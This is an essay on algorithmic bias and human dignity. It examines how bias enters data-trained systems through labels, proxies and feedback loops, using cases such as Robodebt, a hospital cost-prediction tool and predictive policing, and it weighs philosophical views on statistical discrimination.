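Many biased AI systems never use group membership, which is a problem for the claim that they treat people worse because of it. Thomsen describes a program that predicts skill at basketball from height. It has no information about anyone's sex, but it gives women lower scores on average because they tend to be shorter. No sensible person would feel demeaned by this. A loan model that relies on postcodes doesn't use group membership either, yet it may perpetuate the effects of past segregation. Whether a system uses a protected attribute or a proxy therefore doesn't settle whether it offends anyone's dignity.

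The more familiar objection is that disrespect is an attitude and software has no attitudes. A racist bank manager holds Black customers in contempt, whereas a loan model multiplies numbers by weights. For this reason, Thomsen notes, theories that place the wrong of discrimination in the discriminator's mental state fit automated systems poorly. If the objection is right, a biased system can harm people but cannot offend their dignity.

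One reply is that the meaning of an act does not depend on what anybody intended. Reinhardt recommends Hellman's account for algorithms partly because it does not require hostile intent or a victim who feels insulted. Many people never learn how a program has classified them, so they cannot feel insulted by it. Reinhardt also describes "emergent discrimination", in which a learning system combines data and seemingly harmless proxies into a pattern of unequal treatment that even its developers did not foresee.

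Software can produce demeaning images without feeling contempt for anyone. *The Alignment of Values* (Zhao and Ren, 2025) cites a Bloomberg investigation of the image generator Stable Diffusion. More than 80 per cent of the images it generated for "inmate" showed people with darker skin, although people of colour made up less than half of prisoners by official American figures. Viewers see such images in light of a long history of treating dark skin as a sign of criminality, and the images fit that history.

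The reply works less well for decisions that nobody sees. People see an image, but a credit score may pass from one database to another without anyone learning what lowered it. Sahlgren concedes that, on a theory based on harm and social meaning, secret algorithmic discrimination might in a few cases be morally neutral, which is troubling because it seems to reward secrecy. Sahlgren responds that secrecy is wrong on other grounds, since trust, accountability and integrity all depend on openness. That may be true, but it explains only why concealing the discrimination wrongs the applicant, and most people would also object to the discrimination itself.

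Another reply is that the attitude may lie in the people behind the software, who decide which groups to test it on, how many errors to accept and whether to keep using it after complaints. Suppose a hospital learns that its diagnostic software often misses tumours in Black patients, could fix this at modest cost and does nothing for two years. Even if the managers do not dislike Black patients, they have given those patients' lives less weight than the lives of others, which is a failure of respect on almost any theory. Carelessness can reveal the same failure, as when a company tests its product on every group it expects to earn money from and never thinks of the others.

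This second reply is stronger where it applies, but it does not apply to everyone. A developer who tested carefully, disclosed the results and was surprised by an emergent pattern has disrespected nobody. The people the system wrongly rejected could still say that the rejection demeaned them because of what it meant in their society, though it would be false to say that the developer held them in low regard.

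### Reinhardt's use of Kant

Hellman holds that demeaning people is wrong in every society, although what demeans them varies from one society to another. Reinhardt notices that Hellman only briefly explains why it is always wrong, and fills the gap with the duty to respect others from Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* instead of Kant's better-known rule against using people merely as means. This is a good choice because the duty covers an employer who excludes people without using them.

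Kant's duty of respect requires us "to acknowledge practically the dignity of humanity in every one", where "practically" means in what we do. We do not have to admire anyone or even feel respect. The duty is negative, so we fulfil it by refraining from acts that deny people the respect we owe them. They can claim this respect as a right, so we earn no special merit by giving it. Reinhardt concludes that algorithmic discrimination is wrong when it makes demeaning distinctions, because everyone is owed respect.

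A duty about conduct suits automated decisions much better than a duty about feelings would, but it must still apply to someone, and Reinhardt leaves open who that is. The duty might somehow transfer to the technology, or people who witness a violation might have a derived duty to respond, even if they did not commit it. If only human beings are moral agents, as the Vatican holds, the duty cannot transfer to the technology. The second possibility makes the bank look too much like a bystander, since it chose the loan model and acts on its scores. It seems simpler to say that the bank uses the model to make the demeaning distinction. This works well once the bank knows what the model does. If the bank could not have known, it is unclear whether it has broken Kant's duty at all, and Reinhardt does not claim to settle the matter.

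### Orwat's wider list

Orwat approaches the subject from German constitutional law and asks when algorithmic sorting of people puts their dignity at risk. The answer is a list of six factors:

- Organisations judge people by generalisations, using proxies that have no intelligible link to what the organisation wants to know and that the people affected cannot contest.
- A system with some remaining risk of discrimination reaches so many people that certain groups carry a higher risk than others, as if they had inferior moral worth.
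- People "consent" to uses of their data whose criteria and consequences they cannot understand.
- The law regulates fully automated decisions inadequately, along with the part that human decision-makers play in them.
- People lose control of the detailed profiles that others compile about them, and so of the image others have of them.
- States and companies become so dominant that people cannot negotiate, object or go elsewhere.

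Orwat thinks these factors matter more where people depend on the service, as with housing, health care, welfare or asylum. The factors can endanger dignity alone or together.

Only the first two have much to do with bias, because the other four could all occur in a perfectly accurate system that treated every group alike. Orwat accepts this and warns that even accurate profiles are a problem if they override people's control over how others see them. On this view, dignity has at least as much to do with having a say in decisions about oneself as with equal treatment.

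The list also shows how easily the concept of a dignity violation expands. Hardly anyone understands the privacy terms they accept online, and if accepting them without understanding violated dignity, which is an absolute right in Germany, most of the internet would be unlawful there. Orwat avoids this conclusion by writing of a "violation or restriction" of dignity and calling for more work on what counts as a violation. Mario Martini and David Nink, two German legal scholars whom Orwat cites, define a violation more narrowly. In their view, a computer that decides about someone turns that person into an object only if it imposes a disadvantage and the person has no proper way to contest it. They propose that the authority tell people that the decision was automated, explain the main reasons on request, and hear their side in a review.

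### Whether dignity adds anything

Some philosophers would drop the word "dignity". In a 2003 *British Medical Journal* editorial, "Dignity is a useless concept", the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that appeals to dignity in medical ethics are either vague restatements of other principles, chiefly respect for persons and their autonomy, or mere slogans. By her reasoning, the phrase "and human dignity" in the Rome Call's fourth principle is redundant if deleting it would not leave developers free to do anything more.

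Macklin objects that dignity is vague and redundant. On vagueness, Zhao and Ren note that law needs certainty and that critics would prefer more precise concepts. They reply that dignity helps define what it means to be human and prompts debate about the limits of human authority. This reply is weak because a word can start a useful debate and still be too vague to decide a case.

Case law gives a better answer. Orwat points out that courts have given dignity a definite meaning over decades of decisions. A German lawyer can say with some confidence that the state may not compile a complete profile of someone's personality or record their intimate conversations at home, and that racial discrimination is an attack on dignity as well as on equality. However, this shows only that dignity can acquire a definite meaning where a court has authority to give it one, and signing the Rome Call does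 not bind a company in California to German constitutional law.

In German law, dignity rules out weighing, while equality does not. Lawmakers may sometimes justify an ordinary inequality by its benefits, but they may not justify an indignity this way. This is at least one reply to the charge that dignity is redundant, which is separate from the charge that it is unclear. Becker (2022), in *Dignity in Digital Ethics*, argues that dignity also captures parts of morality that other concepts hardly reach, above all a demand for careful treatment that considers a person's particular situation and role. A welfare office that was equally careless with everyone could satisfy a rule of equal treatment, but its clients could still complain that it violated their dignity.

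Macklin could reply that "respect for persons" would support the same complaint. She may be right, since Kant's duty of respect is hard to separate from his idea of dignity. If so, the Rome Call could have used either term, and the choice matters less than whether respect demands something beyond fairness.

### Robodebt and the film list

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of this. From 2015, the government used an automated process to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The calculation was simple arithmetic and involved no machine learning. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported to the welfare office each fortnight.

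Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income while she received benefits in the second half. Averaged over the whole year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 during her 13 fortnights on benefits. In such cases the government sent letters demanding repayment and left recipients to prove the debt wrong, often with payslips several years old. It raised debts against hundreds of thousands of people. In 2019 it conceded in court that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and in 2023 a royal commission concluded that the scheme was neither fair nor legal and had made many people feel like criminals.

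The scheme fits the object formula closely. Officials treated an average as a fact about the woman's life and required her to disprove it, though they could have learned the truth by asking her employer. The scheme also largely met Martini and Nink's condition for an offence to dignity, because people could object in principle but many had no realistic way to do so.

Orwat mentions Robodebt as an example of how discrimination can humiliate people, along with SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. This is partly right, because the calculation was statistically biased against people with uneven earnings, and everyone it pursued had at some time needed welfare. The government might not have dared to treat company directors in the same way. But bias against a group was not what made the treatment degrading. If the tax office had sent the same false demands to people of every income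 and background, each of them would still have faced an accusation based on a fiction and had to prove their innocence. Prejudice against welfare recipients may explain why officials tolerated the scheme for so long, but the woman's complaint doesn't depend on it. An audit that found equal error rates for men and women, or for every ethnic group, would not have resolved her complaint either.

Examples of bias without indignity are easier to find. A film service might suggest Westerns to viewers over 65 slightly more often than their viewing habits warrant. This bias is systematic, follows a protected attribute, and makes the service slightly worse for older people, some of whom have to scroll past a few films they don't want. It would be absurd to put this in the same category as apartheid. If it did offend dignity, and dignity can't be weighed against anything, the service would have to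 stop operating until it had removed every trace of the bias, which would also be absurd.

Sahlgren's thesis leaves out recommender systems because it concentrates on decisions that clearly and significantly affect people's social and economic position. High stakes make an offence to dignity more likely, since people who decide about homes and livelihoods can hardly claim that their carelessness didn't matter. But bias can be demeaning even when the stakes are low. The "inmate" pictures deprived nobody of a loan or a job, yet they were more demeaning than the Westerns. If the film service recommended prison dramas to Black viewers because they were Black, its bias would go from harmless to insulting, even though viewers would have to scroll no further than before.

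### What "thus" can mean

The "thus" in the Rome Call's sentence cannot mean that avoiding bias is enough to safeguard dignity, because a scheme could treat all groups alike and still degrade people in the way Robodebt did. It also cannot mean that every bias offends dignity, because the film service's bias does not.

The Call's wording suggests something weaker. In the Call's section on ethics, the Pontifical Academy for Life wrote that AI must protect people's freedom and dignity, and that "this must be done by" safeguarding their rights so that algorithms do not discriminate against them. Here non-discrimination is a means of protecting dignity. Under the heading of inclusion, the Rome Call's web page states that systems must not discriminate "because every human being has equal dignity", which makes dignity the reason for the rule. The two statements are consistent, since dignity can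 be the reason for a rule that also helps protect it, though the rule doesn't protect dignity from every threat.

On this reading, "thus" means that people's equal worth is a reason to avoid bias, because avoiding it is one way of respecting that worth. The reason is strongest where a bias demeans people or where those responsible have shown that they care less about some people than others. It is weak or absent for a trivial bias in a list of films. Many biases fall between these cases because they cause real losses without insulting anyone. For example, a loan model built in good faith and carefully tested may still underrate some good borrowers. The principle can still cover such biases because it mentions fairness as well as dignity, and a borrower can have a fairness claim without showing that anyone has degraded her.

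## How a system trained on data comes to act on bias

People who build and use a system that learns from data make a series of ordinary decisions, from what it should predict to what staff do with its answers. Bias can enter at each of them, even if nobody intends it.

### Goals, samples and labels

Someone first has to decide what the system should predict. An employer who wants good employees has no direct record of who is good, so the employer has to choose a substitute measure. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, considers an employer who chooses punctuality. If immigrants are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic jams and late trains will delay them more often, and the model will rate them lower even if they do the rest of the job better. This can happen with accurate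 attendance records, because the employer has mistakenly treated punctuality as a measure of the whole job.

The next decision is whose records to collect, and some people are easier to record than others. Boston's Street Bump app collected data on road conditions from volunteers' phones as they drove. If fewer people in poor neighbourhoods own smartphones, the app detects fewer of the bad roads there, and a city that relied on it alone would repair fewer of them. The app could therefore disadvantage poor people even though it held no information about who was poor. Boston knew of the problem and aimed to correct for it.

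Each example also needs a label, its entry for the target variable, such as "repaid" or "hired". Many labels record a human judgement. In the 1980s a British medical school based a program for sorting applications on its earlier admissions decisions. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff had done so. Labels can also create a difference where none existed. Fazelpour and Danks point out that if assessors rate two equally good people differently, a model will learn the mistake, and later decisions based on the model will give that mistake real effects.

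### Health costs and health needs

The classic case of a bad label comes from American health care. Many hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use commercial tools to predict which patients will need the most care. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The tool used data from insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but its makers had deliberately left out race.

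The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and medical records showing how ill these patients turned out to be. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

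The software was trained to predict each patient's health care costs in the following year, and it did so with little racial bias. Among patients with the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that poorer patients have trouble reaching a doctor even when they are insured, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Software that predicted costs accurately was therefore bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

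To estimate the effect, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The second figure probably overstates what better software could achieve, because the swaps relied on knowing how ill people actually became.

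In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three new models, again without race, that differed only in their label. When the label was total cost, 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0 per cent when the label was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients: its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, against 16.5 per cent for the model trained on total cost. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable label, since the programme was partly meant to save money.

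The doctors who made the final decisions hardly corrected the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, while random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3 per cent.

*Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, in Becker's Hospital Review, identifies the software's maker as Optum. The company repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to build such improvements into a later version. The reduction is encouraging because they achieved it by changing what the software predicted, without new mathematics or data on race.

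### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

Developers also choose the input data, the facts about each person that the model may use. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a model of stroke risk that relied on colon cancer screening and sinusitis, although neither is relevant to strokes. Both are signs that a patient sees doctors often, so the model may work less well for people who rarely see one.

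Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs leaves its proxies in place, and an example shows how much harm a single proxy can do. Suppose 1,000 people from group X and 1,000 from group Y, all equally well qualified, once applied to a company. Its managers hired 30 per cent of X and 60 per cent of Y. In group X, 80 per cent live in the north of the city and 20 per cent in the south. In group Y, the proportions are reversed. The managers ignored district, so within each group they hired the same share of applicants from the north as from the south.

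| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from X | 800 | 200 |
| Applicants from Y | 200 | 800 |
| Hired from X | 240 | 60 |
| Hired from Y | 120 | 480 |
| All hired | 360 of 1,000 | 540 of 1,000 |

The company deletes the group column and trains a model that uses only the applicant's district. The model learns that the company hired 36 per cent of northerners and 54 per cent of southerners. If the company now recommends everyone who scores above 50 per cent, it recommends all the southerners and none of the northerners, which means 20 per cent of X and 80 per cent of Y. The managers hired members of X at half the rate of members of Y, but the model recommends them at a quarter of the rate.

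Much of the disparity comes from the cut-off, which turns an 18-point difference between the districts' scores into a recommendation for everyone in one district and nobody in the other. If the company instead used the scores as odds in a lottery, it would hire 39.6 per cent of X and 50.4 per cent of Y, a smaller gap than the managers left. Deleting the group column helped a little, since a model given only the group would score X at 30 and Y at 60 and recommend everyone in Y and nobody in X. But the company still ends up with a worse disparity than it started with.

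It could delete the district too, but the model would then have no information about the applicants and would score them all at 45 per cent. Real models have far more inputs, but many of these carry traces of group membership or past discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites a 2009 study in which researchers could predict which men were gay from their Facebook friends. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, in an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, describe the resulting "hard choice" between removing all the data and keeping biased data.

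In the example, the deeper fault is in the label, which records whom the managers hired rather than who could do the job. If the company could train the model on a fair measure of ability, and able people were spread evenly over the city, the two districts would score the same and using the district would do no harm. But the company knows only how the people it hired performed. Fazelpour and Danks call this the selective labels problem. Universities have it too, because they never learn how the applicants they turned away would have done.

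Deleting an input can still be worthwhile. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when a label is a poor measure of the outcome that matters, an extra input can improve predictions of the label but worsen predictions of that outcome. They imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If where people live has little effect on whether they offend, this person has probably committed fewer crimes than the other, because police there catch a larger share of offenders. A model trained on arrests that uses neighbourhood as an input will nevertheless give this person the higher score. That score correctly forecasts arrest but not crime, so it is better to leave the neighbourhood out.

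Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same effect in the synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past costs, race, sex and age. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model identified more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients. But to know which inputs to drop, a developer must know or guess how each one relates to the true outcome, and developers often use a substitute label because nobody has measured the true outcome.

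### What the program optimises and where people use it

Learning programs are often trained to minimise the total number of mistakes, so a large group counts for more than a small one. Suppose 900 applicants belong to a majority and 100 to a minority. One rule misjudges 5 per cent of the majority and 40 per cent of the minority, which makes 45 + 40 = 85 mistakes. Another misjudges 10 per cent of each group, which makes 100. A program that minimises mistakes will choose the first rule, although it misjudges minority applicants four times as often as the second. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) makes the general point that a system can be highly accurate on average while it systematically discriminates against particular subgroups. Whether 15 fewer mistakes justify the higher error rate for the minority is a question of fairness, which a developer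 decides without realising it if they never look at the groups separately.

A model that works well where its developers built it may fail elsewhere. Fazelpour and Danks doubt that a model of student success from a small private university in the United States would suit a large public university in China, where different things cause students to succeed. Users can also misread what a model predicts. If it predicts who will drop out, but staff think it predicts who will get low grades, they will offer help to the wrong students. A good predictor also may not cause the outcome it predicts. Students who take advanced classes succeed more often, but a university would be foolish to move everyone from remedial classes into advanced ones.

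### Feedback and predictive policing

Once a system is in use, its decisions can affect the data it learns from next. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal amounts of crime, but past records happen to show 60 crimes in one and 40 in the other. Every night the police send their only patrol to the neighbourhood with more recorded crime, and the patrol finds and records one crime. After 100 nights the records show 160 crimes in the first neighbourhood and 40 in the second. The first neighbourhood's share has risen from 60 to 80 per cent although the actual crime has not changed, and the records now appear to be strong evidence that the police were right to patrol there.

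Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for this effect in an algorithm published by PredPol, an American company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. The algorithm divides a city into squares and adapts a method for predicting the aftershocks of earthquakes. It estimates the rate of crime in square $n$ at time $t$ as

$$\lambda_n(t)=\mu_n+\sum_{t_i^n<t}\theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i^n)}$$

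Here $\mu_n$ is the square's background rate, and each crime recorded there at an earlier time $t_i^n$ adds a boost. The size of the boost depends on $\theta$, and $\omega$ sets how fast it fades. The formula has no term for race, but every crime that officers record in a square raises that square's score and makes another patrol there more likely.

Lum and Isaac estimated drug use in Oakland, California, by applying a national health survey to a synthetic population that matched the city's, then compared the estimates with police records of drug crime. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city and roughly equal between races, yet two areas with mostly non-White and poor residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. When the researchers ran a predictive policing algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011, it targeted Black people at about twice the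 rate of White people. They then assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these crimes to the records. The algorithm's forecasts became increasingly concentrated on the areas it had already targeted. In Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, Lum said that the algorithm itself was working properly, since it had learned the patterns in its data as it was supposed to.

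This was a simulation, and the 20 per cent was an assumption. PredPol also objected to the choice of drug crime. According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company said that it did not forecast drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. A related objection was that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. That answers the objection only in part, because victims report most burglaries, whereas the police discover many drug offences.

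A field experiment supports the company. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used data from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Mohler had earlier helped to publish PredPol's algorithm. Each day, either the algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, chose 20 small target areas to mark on officers' maps. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's days. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but more crime also occurred in those areas, and arrests per crime were no higher.

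The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts did. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show whether arrests were biased to begin with. It was also poorly suited to detecting feedback, because the two kinds of map alternated within the same divisions, so crimes that officers recorded on the algorithm's days could also influence the analysts' maps.

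The danger therefore depends on how much the police determine what enters the records. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, gives an extreme case. After New York's police changed their strategy, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, with the highest proportion in mostly Black and Latino neighbourhoods. A twentyfold rise in public marijuana use is not a plausible explanation. Records of crimes that victims report depend less on patrols, but they are also biased. Isaac cites American surveys in which victims had reported only 32 per cent of property crimes, and non-White victims reported less often than others. A burglary forecast based on such records could therefore lead police to send too few officers to the neighbourhoods that most need protection.

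### How language models differ

A loan model has one target and a fixed set of columns, and the bank knows what the model is for, but people use language models for purposes that their developers never considered. A language model learns any association between a group and a trait that is common in its training text, because the association helps it predict the next word. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives an early example from translation software. Turkish uses the same pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", but Google Translate turned "o bir doktor" into "he is a doctor" and "o bir hemşire" into "she is a nurse".

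Developers cannot delete a protected attribute from ordinary prose, because names, pronouns and dialect reveal it. Crude filters make the data more biased. Abeba Birhane, in an entry on algorithmic bias for OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes blocklists that developers use to keep offensive text out of training data. In trying to reduce one bias, these blocklists produced a biased sample, because they removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities, including discussions of sexual health among gay and transgender people.

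If human raters mark down openly prejudiced answers during post-training, the model gives fewer of them, but the underlying association may remain and affect other answers. Birhane reports that Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found language models making racist associations with African American dialect even when the text never mentioned race. Training on human feedback had hidden the racism without removing it. A company that tested its model only by asking it about Black people might find nothing wrong, and then use the model to assess letters written in that dialect.

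Post-training could also reverse a bias. If raters reliably penalise answers that slight women but seldom penalise answers that slight men, a model may learn to favour women over equally qualified men. Developers therefore can't tell from the training text alone which group a finished model favours, and have to test it on the task in question.

### Wrong data and unjust worlds

The slogan "bias in, bias out" doesn't distinguish between situations that call for different responses. Sometimes the data are inaccurate. Oakland's police records showed vast differences in drug crime between neighbourhoods where a health survey suggested only small ones. The remedy is to measure better, for example by using surveys instead of arrests. A system that stops treating arrests as a count of crimes becomes both more accurate and less biased.

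In other cases the data accurately describe an unjust world, as with the university whose racism held minority students back. More careful records would show the same gap, but the university can change how it uses the prediction. As Fazelpour and Danks observe, a model that harms minority applicants when it guides admissions may benefit them when it guides offers of support. The model will keep predicting worse outcomes for minority students until the university deals with the racism.

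The same data can belong to both cases. The hospital's cost figures accurately recorded spending, which reflected unequal access to care, but they were a poor measure of how ill people were. The hospital could correct the measure by changing the label, even while access remained unequal. But a better label only helps identify the patients whom the health system has underserved, and they still need treatment.

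Data can also be accurate and have no known injustice behind them, though that may only mean that nobody has looked. Suppose that 18-year-old drivers have more accidents than 40-year-olds simply because they have had less practice. An insurer that charges them more has no error to correct and no past wrong to repair. A careful 18-year-old may still object to paying for other people's accidents, and better statistics about 18-year-olds would not resolve her objection.

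## Whether it is unfair to judge a person by statistics about a group

Statistical discrimination means treating individuals according to what is true on average of a group they belong to. An insurer practises it when it charges a careful 18-year-old more because of other young drivers' accidents. In *Differences That Make a Difference*, Hinsch traces the concept to the economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow, who used it in the 1970s to explain how people could discriminate without despising anyone. If women of a certain age leave promising careers more often than men, an employer may hesitate to promote any woman of that age. Hinsch imagines an ambitious woman who has never thought of leaving answering, "Don't judge me by my group!"

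People usually discriminate on the basis of group statistics because they lack information about the individual. Orwat gives the example of judging pilots' ability by their age, which is easy to look up, whereas testing each pilot thoroughly takes time and money.

Suppose a bank earns $50 on every $1,000 loan that a customer repays and loses $600 on every default. In one group, 10 of every 100 borrowers default. If the bank lends to 100 of them, it earns 90 × 50 = $4,500 and loses 10 × 600 = $6,000, for a net loss of $1,500. In another group, only 4 of every 100 default, so the same number of loans makes a profit of 96 × 50 − 4 × 600 = $2,400. If the bank knows nothing else about the applicants, it will lend to the second group and refuse the first. Its statistics are correct and it has no ill will toward anyone, but 90 of every 100 people it refuses would have repaid.

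The bank could instead charge the first group more. At about $67 a loan, the 90 who repay would cover the losses from the 10 who don't. Nobody would be turned away, but the reliable borrowers would have the same complaint as the careful 18-year-old, because they would be paying for other people's defaults.

### The right to be treated as an individual

Many people would say the bank has violated these 90 people's right to be treated as individuals. Philosophers disagree about what such a right requires, and some doubt that it exists.

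The simplest version of the view that such judgments are unfair forbids any use of group data. Beeghly (2018) rejects this as absurd in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*. A five-year-old who has lost her mother in a supermarket sees someone in a uniform and expects help, because shop staff help lost children. She judges a stranger by apparent group membership and does nothing wrong. Some philosophers therefore limit the ban to certain groups, such as those defined by race or sex.

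Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, which Beeghly quotes, is almost the opposite. We treat people as individuals if we take account of all the relevant information reasonably available to us, including statistics. Under this definition, the bank may use the 10 per cent figure, but it must also look at an applicant's own repayment record if it can easily get it. Beeghly objects that this doesn't explain why people matter. A woman who ignores half of what she knows about a cup has failed to treat it as an individual, but she hasn't wronged it.

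Eidelson argues in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* that people are individuals in the morally important sense because they can make choices and thereby partly shape their characters. Judging them without regard to these choices is like judging a work of art while ignoring everything the artist did to the materials. This is the reasoning behind the two conditions mentioned earlier, that we weigh the available evidence of people's choices and respect their capacity to choose. The second condition still allows statistical guesses. In Beeghly's example, a guest at a party may expect a woman to pick up a baby because women often like babies, but not because the guest believes biology gives her no choice.

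### Young drivers, airport searches and parole

A strict ban on group data would stop insurers from setting premiums by age, type of car or annual mileage, since all of these put drivers into groups. Everyone would pay the same, and 40-year-olds would subsidise 18-year-olds. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, the insurer may use age but must also use the driver's record, and perhaps data from a device in the car that registers speed and braking. A careful driver would get a fairer price, but the insurer would know wherever she went. Orwat sees a dilemma here, because collecting more personal data to treat people as individuals can violate their right to control those data. Orwat would leave them in control, which in this case would mean making the device optional. Eidelson's account requires only that the insurer give weight to her driving once there is evidence of it. There is very little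 when she has just passed her test, so she would still pay more at first.

Airport security is a harder case for Lippert-Rasmussen's definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that passengers are not all equally likely to carry forbidden items, yet most people think it fair to scan everyone's bags and are suspicious of extra checks for some. An airport that treats all passengers alike ignores relevant information, such as the fact that a passenger has flown every week for 20 years without incident. According to the encyclopedia, Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that equality sometimes requires us to ignore individual differences. Scanning everyone also has the advantage that officers assess each passenger individually, by looking inside each bag before they decide whether its owner may board. Eidelson's conditions hardly apply, since the airport makes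 no judgement about anyone's character.

Suppose a parole board uses a score that counts the convictions of a prisoner's parents and brothers, because these correlate with reoffending. COMPAS, a risk tool used in many American courts, considers the criminal history of family and friends. A ban on group data would exclude such records. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, the board would have to consider them if they improved the prediction.

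Eidelson's account would allow the board to consider the brothers' convictions, provided it also gave proper weight to what the prisoner has done. He gives the example of an employer who rejects a job applicant because of a criminal record, despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation. A prisoner who has learned a trade and stayed out of trouble for six years could make the same complaint if his brothers' convictions outweighed those efforts. But even if the score properly reflected his efforts, the convictions might still keep him in prison for longer. Many people would object to that too, probably in part because it looks like punishing a man for his brothers' crimes. Neither Lippert-Rasmussen's definition nor Eidelson's conditions explain this part of the objection, because both concern how well the board judges him.

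### Schauer's objection

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), doubted that it is wrong to rely on a sound generalisation merely because it has exceptions. In his view, all judgement relies on generalisation, and what we call individual assessment only uses finer categories. For example, a driving examiner watches someone drive for half an hour and infers how people who drive like that will behave for years afterwards.

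Finer categories can reduce the number of people the bank wrongly refuses. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in the riskier group have saved regularly, and that only 2 of these savers default, compared with 8 of the other 50. The bank can now make 48 × 50 − 2 × 600 = $1,200 by lending to the savers, and it refuses the rest. It then wrongly refuses 42 people instead of 90. But those 42 are 84 per cent of the people it still refuses, and each of them can make the same complaint as the 90 did. More data would reduce the number further, though the bank would never know for certain whether any one applicant would repay.

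Eidelson accepts much of this. He distinguishes a thin sense of treating people as individuals, which just means using narrower categories, from the respect for autonomy that he thinks people are owed. The thin sense applies to dogs as well. A town treats dogs as individuals if it tests each one for aggression instead of banning certain breeds. Whether testing is worthwhile depends on how burdensome the tests are and how much harm the mistakes do.

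Individual assessment can also be less fair than a rule, because it gives the person deciding more opportunities to act on prejudice. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a finding by Albright about American judges who could override bail recommendations based on risk scores. The judges were more likely to demand cash bail against the recommendation for Black defendants than for White ones.

Schauer's objection defeats the general ban on group data, but it doesn't show that every accurate category is acceptable. His critics have given several reasons why some are not.

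### Facts that people can change

One reply appeals to self-determination. A savings record and a postcode both place an applicant in a category, but her savings record results from her own decisions and she can improve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related argument by Jorgensen, who holds that people are entitled to know which factors may affect their scores so that they can decide how to act. A rejected applicant can act on a bank's advice to save regularly for a year, but not on being told that people from her ethnic group default too often. The same reasoning explains much of what is wrong with the parole score, since a prisoner has no control over who his brothers are.

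However, some facts that people don't choose, such as a pilot's eyesight, have to count. People's choices also depend on their circumstances. A woman whose rent takes most of her pay may be reliable and still have no savings. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". Disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay struggle to prove it. A bank that judged applicants only by their choices could still misjudge the poor more often than the rich.

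### Compounding injustice

Deborah Hellman objects to some accurate predictions because of what caused the patterns they rely on. On her view, as the encyclopedia explains it, anyone who deals with victims of an injustice has a moral reason not to prolong it or extend it to other parts of the victims' lives. The average Black American has less wealth and income than the average White American. If past discrimination caused this, a bank that rejects Black applicants for having too little wealth adds to the harm from that discrimination, even if it never learns anyone's race.

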